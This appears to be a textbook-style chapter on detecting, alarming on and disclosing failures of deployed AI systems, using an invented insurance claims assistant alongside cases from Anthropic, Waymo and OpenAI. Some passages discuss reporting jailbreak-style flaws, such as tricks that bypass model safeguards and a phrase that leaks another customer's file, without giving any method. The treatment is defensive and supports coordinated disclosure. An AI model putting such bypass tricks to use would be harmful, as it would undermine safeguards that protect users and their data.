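A system can also get worse because of the computers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, and it sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

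The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change to Anthropic's traffic balancing on 29 August made the bug worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

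Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had not caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Averages are also poor at revealing this kind of fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request was 10 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.08 percentage points. The insurer needs about 350 checked claims to confirm a rise more than twenty times as large.

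Users' complaints were less precise than a benchmark, but they described output from the affected servers, and specific examples of strange behaviour helped Anthropic isolate the bugs. Anthropic fixed the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It also said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The insurer's daily set of 200 claims should likewise go through the same servers as customers' claims, because a separate test machine could work correctly while the live servers had a fault.

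### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), with both in place, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

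On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

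Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence from bus cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. After an incident in Atlanta, the district reviewed its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. By 20 November it had counted 19 violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026 and that the district said violations had continued after the recall.

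Waymo's monitoring had found the original fault without these cameras. But the cameras film a passing car whether or not the car's software treats the event as an error, so the district's records provided an independent check on the fix.

One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A software fix for cars that move off too soon would not have prevented this violation, because the error was in the remote assistant's answer.

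In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update. That doesn't prove the fix failed, because the period after the update is much longer than the period before it, and more people were looking for violations. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the following year, 60% would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. NHTSA's notice doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus.

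Waymo told CBS News that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Checking that claim would also require the number of school bus encounters for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo later said it had received no citations since March 2026. If the district's cameras were still running, the lack of citations is better evidence of improvement than the software update itself.

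### Privacy

Handlers have to read claims to decide them, but a company that runs a chatbot may have promised not to read its users' conversations. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its investigation of the August bugs by limiting which conversations its engineers could examine.

Companies can study usage without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Larger groups protect people's privacy better but hide more detail, a trade-off that Rao and colleagues also describe. If the insurer hid every group of fewer than 50 customers, its analysts would miss a new fault affecting 30 customers with blocked drains. Such tools also show what people ask for but not whether the answers are right, so the insurer would still need some customers' permission to check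 their cases.

### Too many alarms

An alarm set at four floods in 20 claims would go off falsely in only 1.6% of batches, but the insurer receives 25 batches a day, so it would get about 145 false alarms a year. If only two real storms arrive in that time, staff will soon learn to ignore the alarm, as nurses at Michigan tired of the sepsis alerts.

Counting flood claims over a whole day works much better. Among 500 claims the insurer normally expects 25 flood claims, and an alarm set at 45 would go off by chance only about once in twenty years. It would detect a rise to 12% on about 98% of days, though the warning would come a few hours later. These rates assume that flood claims arrive independently, but a single flooded street could produce many claims at once and set off the alarm.

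Adding more measures increases the number of false alarms. Twenty unrelated drift tests a day at the 5% level produce an average of one false alarm a day, while at the 0.1% level they produce one every 50 days. The insurer should also record what staff did after each alarm and drop alarms that never lead to action. Constantly asking customers for feedback does not solve the problem, since workshop participants told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

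### Choosing a response in advance

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it and knows what to do. The insurer could write down rules like these before release:

| What monitoring finds | Response | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Floods exceed 10% of the past week's claims | Narrow the conditions: handlers decide all flood claims | The share stays below 10% for a week |
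| The running total of errors reaches its alarm level | Refer more claims by raising the confidence threshold | A fresh random sample meets the 2% tolerance |
| Errors rise just after a new version | Roll back to the old version | The new version passes every retest |
| The assistant releases another customer's data | Withdraw the assistant | Staff find the cause, fix it and test the access controls |

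Each response works only for some causes. Rolling back can't fix errors caused by a storm or a change in policy terms, because the old version would make the same mistakes. Referring more claims catches few of the errors the system makes with high confidence. Narrowing the conditions works if the system can reliably recognise the cases it should no longer decide.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to narrow its conditions by keeping its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). If it had agreed, Waymo would have lost rides at busy times of day, but it would have kept its cars away from most stopped school buses until the district's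 cameras could show whether the fixes worked.

Withdrawing a system stops its errors, but someone still has to do its work. If the insurer switched off its assistant, its backlog would grow by 420 claims a day. A company that has not arranged for extra staff or a slower manual service will be tempted to leave a failing system running.

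## Telling users, deployers, regulators and other developers

The insurer can limit the conditions in which its assistant is used. But a customer who gets a wrong refusal doesn't know that the assistant handles floods poorly, and neither does another insurer that uses the same model. The information that people outside the company need depends on what they have to decide.

| Who | What they decide | What they need | In the claims example |
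|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to trust an answer | Which kinds of answer are often wrong, and how to get a person to check | A warning about refused flood claims |
| Deployers | Whether and where to use a model | Tested conditions, failure rates and notice of changes | The error rate on scanned letters |
| The model's developer | What to fix | Reports it can reproduce | Two drain claims that differ in one phrase |
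| Regulators | Whether to step in | Test evidence and prompt reports of incidents | A release of another customer's data |
| Other developers | What to test in their own models | Kinds of failure likely to recur | Decisions that turn on irrelevant wording |

### A warning people can use

Many AI products carry a notice that they may make mistakes. This is true of every system, so the notice doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The insurer could use its fresh sample of 300 flood claims to write a more useful one. The example is invented, including its dates and version numbers.

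| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Flood claims of up to $5,000 on home policies |
| Failure rate | 18 wrong decisions in 300 randomly chosen past claims (6%) |
| 95% interval | 3.8% to 9.3% |
| Test date | 2–20 March 2026 |
| Version | Assistant 1.4, built on the supplier's model of 15 January 2026 |
| Consequence | Mostly wrongful refusals, often when water came up through a drain |
| Fallback | Handlers decide all flood claims once floods pass 10% of the past week's claims; any customer can ask for a handler's review |
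| Not tested | Landslides |

Readers can tell from the version and date when the entry no longer applies. The supplier's next model got 11% of the same claims wrong, about twice the rate in the old entry, so anyone still relying on that entry after the update would have expected too few errors.

A customer needs less detail and a different error rate. She already knows whether her claim was refused or paid, so she wants to know how often that kind of decision is wrong. Suppose the assistant refused 60 of the 300 flood claims and paid the other 240, and 15 of its 18 errors were wrongful refusals. Then 25% of its refusals and 1.25% of its payments were wrong. A customer who read that 6% of flood decisions are wrong would trust a refusal far too much.

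An insurer's letter refusing a flood claim could tell the claimant that a computer made the decision, that about one in four of its flood refusals is wrong, and that a handler will review the claim if she replies. An insurer that has to disclose this may decide to send every flood refusal to a handler instead.

### What people infer from a few answers

Without this kind of information, people judge a system by the answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

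For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the second right. When the answer did change their estimate, it could mislead them. People who saw Llama 2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong.

A better model can produce worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. A user of the first model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic. But a user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may give it all her maths questions, and get wrong answers to every single-variable calculus question.

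The researchers then compared eight models, all now old, using a program trained on the survey to estimate what people would believe. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users were willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, and worst when they required 99%. The scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so GPT-4's last place means little.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. In the experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI model's. Zhou and colleagues cite one study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and another in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems improved. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an economic problem, in which a model's value depends on both its average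 quality and whether users can find out where it is reliable.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use a system that drew diagrams, with error rates set at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the system less. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. This suggests that a developer can't count on users to treat a failure on an easy task as a special warning, though the study doesn't rule out a difference and tested only diagrams.

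Neither experiment tested whether a written statement of limits improves people's judgement. The insurer could test its letter by sending the old wording to half of the customers whose flood claims it refuses and the new wording to the other half. If the new wording works, more of the wrongly refused customers who receive it will ask for a review. To identify the wrongly refused customers, handlers would have to check every refusal in both groups, including those nobody appealed.

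### From model cards to system cards

Developers usually describe a model's limits in a model card, a short document that gives the model's intended uses, the uses it is not meant for, how they tested it, and the results for different groups and conditions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, with separate error rates by age and gender. The insurer's flood entry follows the same idea.

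Developers of leading language models now often publish a system card with a major release. It usually covers dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse and the model's conduct, along with benchmark scores. This is useful to regulators and safety researchers, but an insurer that wants to know how often the model misreads scanned letters will rarely find the answer there, and the developer may not have tested it. The developer could still publish results for each task it has tested, with uncertainty intervals, and list the tasks it has not tested.

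### The Transparency Index

Company disclosure is uneven and may be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

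Some of the fall reflects changes in the index. The 2025 edition has new indicators and includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers also gathered the information for six companies' scores themselves, whereas every company submitted a report in 2024. But some companies stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

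Most companies publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with its test questions. A deployer therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised questions.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for documentation before they buy. If so, a deployer may learn more by asking a company for documentation than by reading what it has published.

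The index measures disclosure, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that its models fail less often. The index is also only a rough guide to whether a company explains where its model fails, because the 2025 edition merged limitations, previously a separate category, with risks.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require some of this information, but they start at different times and none covers every audience.

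| Law | Who must tell whom | What they must provide | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems tell deployers | Instructions that cover accuracy, known limits, foreseeable risks and human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models tell companies that build on them | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, versions, kinds of input and output, and training data | Since 2 August 2025; models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 |
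| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems tell national authorities | Serious incidents | Since 2 August 2026, with a complication explained below |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models tell the public and the state | Intended uses and restrictions for each new model; critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models tell the state | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

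Article 13 comes closest to requiring an entry like the insurer's. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it along with most other duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, says that delays in technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. National Law Review gives the new dates and notes that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed.

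Article 13 may not apply to some systems. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk even if the insurer operated in Europe, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not handling home claims.

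Article 53 is already in force and requires documentation that helps companies understand a model's capabilities and limitations. However, the detailed list in Annex XII doesn't include failure rates on particular tasks, so a supplier could fill in every item and still leave the insurer to discover the flood problem itself.

It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed some rules, including those that decide which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). AI CERTs, a training company, summarises the draft as giving providers two days to report a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure,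 ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents.

The two American laws focus on catastrophic harm. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law would require anyone to report that a model leads an insurer to refuse valid flood claims.

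### Two delays in the Medicare case

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't limit how long the company takes to notice it. In 2026 there were delays in both noticing and reporting an incident involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed in June. OpenAI was aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

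Based on these dates, OpenAI became aware of the access at least a month after it happened, and the government learned of it between 10 and 40 days later. European deadlines give a sense of scale, though they don't apply to an incident in Australia. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit only if it had become aware on or after 26 August.

It is better for a company to send a short first notice of what it knows and what is still uncertain, followed by a fuller report, than to wait until it has worked out what its system did. The first notice may contain mistakes, but the operator of an affected portal has logs that the AI company can't see, and can close the route or warn people while the investigation continues.

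The insurer could follow the same rule when reporting to its supplier. If the assistant releases a customer's data, the insurer would tell the supplier that day, even if it doesn't yet know whether the model, the prompt or the access controls failed.

### Reports from the field

Users and deployers often find failures that the developer missed, but getting a report to the right person is hard. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. One form had 53 fields and another had seven.

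Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need a report to state the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, because the same model may run on a website, in a programming tool and in another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

The insurer could send its supplier a report like this about the drain claims:

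- **Inputs:** two invented claims, identical except that water rose "through the drain" in one and "through the floor" in the other
- **Expected result:** payment of both, as two handlers agreed
- **Actual result:** 17 refusals in 20 runs of the drain version, and none in 20 runs of the other
- **Set-up:** the model's dated version, the full prompt, and access through the supplier's programming interface
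- **Without the insurer's prompt:** 16 refusals in 20 runs of the drain version
- **Disclosure:** not public; the insurer has told no other developer.

Testing without the prompt helps to locate the fault. If the refusals had stopped, the insurer would have needed to fix its own instructions. The last item, whether the flaw is already public, helps the supplier decide how urgent the report is, but only two of the 12 systems include it.

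Software security has a long-established procedure for reporting weaknesses, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a weakness tells the maker privately, and publishes only after the maker has had enough time to deal with it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes extending this to flaws in AI models, including those unrelated to security. If a developer denies that a report concerns security, *Building Trust* (2024) would let the reporter take it to the public programme that assigns reference numbers to software vulnerabilities.

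AI makes the procedure harder in two ways. First, people can usually agree that stolen passwords are a security failure, but they may disagree about whether a model's refusal is a flaw or sensible caution. A model card that clearly states what the system should do helps settle this, and so improves reports. Second, the same flaw may affect models from several companies. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, but a developer that receives a report has little reason to warn its competitors.

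*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that pass reports to everyone affected. A developer could subscribe to reports about its own models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Without one, researchers who break a model's terms of use by probing its safeguards risk losing their accounts or being sued.

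Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It has six required fields and shows further questions only when they apply. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The form handles reports of child sexual abuse material separately and directs people to the proper authorities, because even keeping the evidence may be a crime. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Nobody has yet shown that the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

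According to Rao and colleagues, experts at NIST's monitoring workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents. The experts also noted that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage, and each public database has its own criteria for what to include. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore mean that systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

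### Reasons to hold something back

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything they know about a system's failures. An exact account of how to get past a safeguard would show others how to do it. Customers' conversations contain private information, and the law may forbid a deployer to share them without consent. A company may worry that a plaintiff will quote its list of known failures in court, or that details of its tests will help a competitor.

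These reasons mostly apply to particular details, so they seldom justify saying nothing about a limit. The insurer can say that its assistant wrongly refuses many drain claims without naming a customer, and can reproduce the failure with invented claims. A developer can publish the percentage of test questions that appear in its training data without releasing the questions or the data.

Liability is harder to assess. A published limit may help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a problem, but an internal record could hurt the company more if it had hidden the limit. Fear of liability also gives companies a reason not to look for failures. The duty to report incidents does little to change this, because companies cannot report failures they have not found.

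Withholding information about a failure does harm even when the reason is good. Customers go on accepting wrong refusals, and other deployers have to rediscover the same fault. If a developer keeps a failure secret until it has a fix, people cannot protect themselves in the meantime. Telling them is most valuable when they can act immediately, for example by asking for a review or switching off a tool.

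Tiered disclosure reduces these costs by giving different people different details at different times. Suppose a customer discovers a phrase that makes the assistant show her another person's claim file. The insurer could work to this timetable:

| When | Who learns of it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The supplier and the data protection regulator | The exact phrase, the logs, the affected version and what the insurer has done |
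| Within three days | Customers whose files the assistant released | What it released, to whom if known, and how to get help |
| Within two weeks | Other deployers and developers whose systems may have the fault | The kind of failure, the conditions and a way to block it, but not the phrase |
| After a fix, or after 90 days at the latest | The public | A full account, including the failure rate before and after the fix |

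The final deadline stops a temporary secret from becoming permanent. Ninety days is a common period in software security, though retraining a model may take longer than repairing a program. If the phrase still works on the ninetieth day, the insurer could publish everything else and explain why it is withholding the phrase. A developer also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so those people need a warning and a way to block the failure themselves.

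Longpre and colleagues point out that a central store of reports on unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copies of reports, but every recipient still has to protect the copies it holds.

The insurer needs no such timetable for disclosing that the assistant refuses drain claims. Hardly anyone could misuse that information, and every customer with a flooded basement has a reason to know it. The insurer should publish the limit as soon as it has checked the finding, and write to the customers whose drain claims it has already refused.
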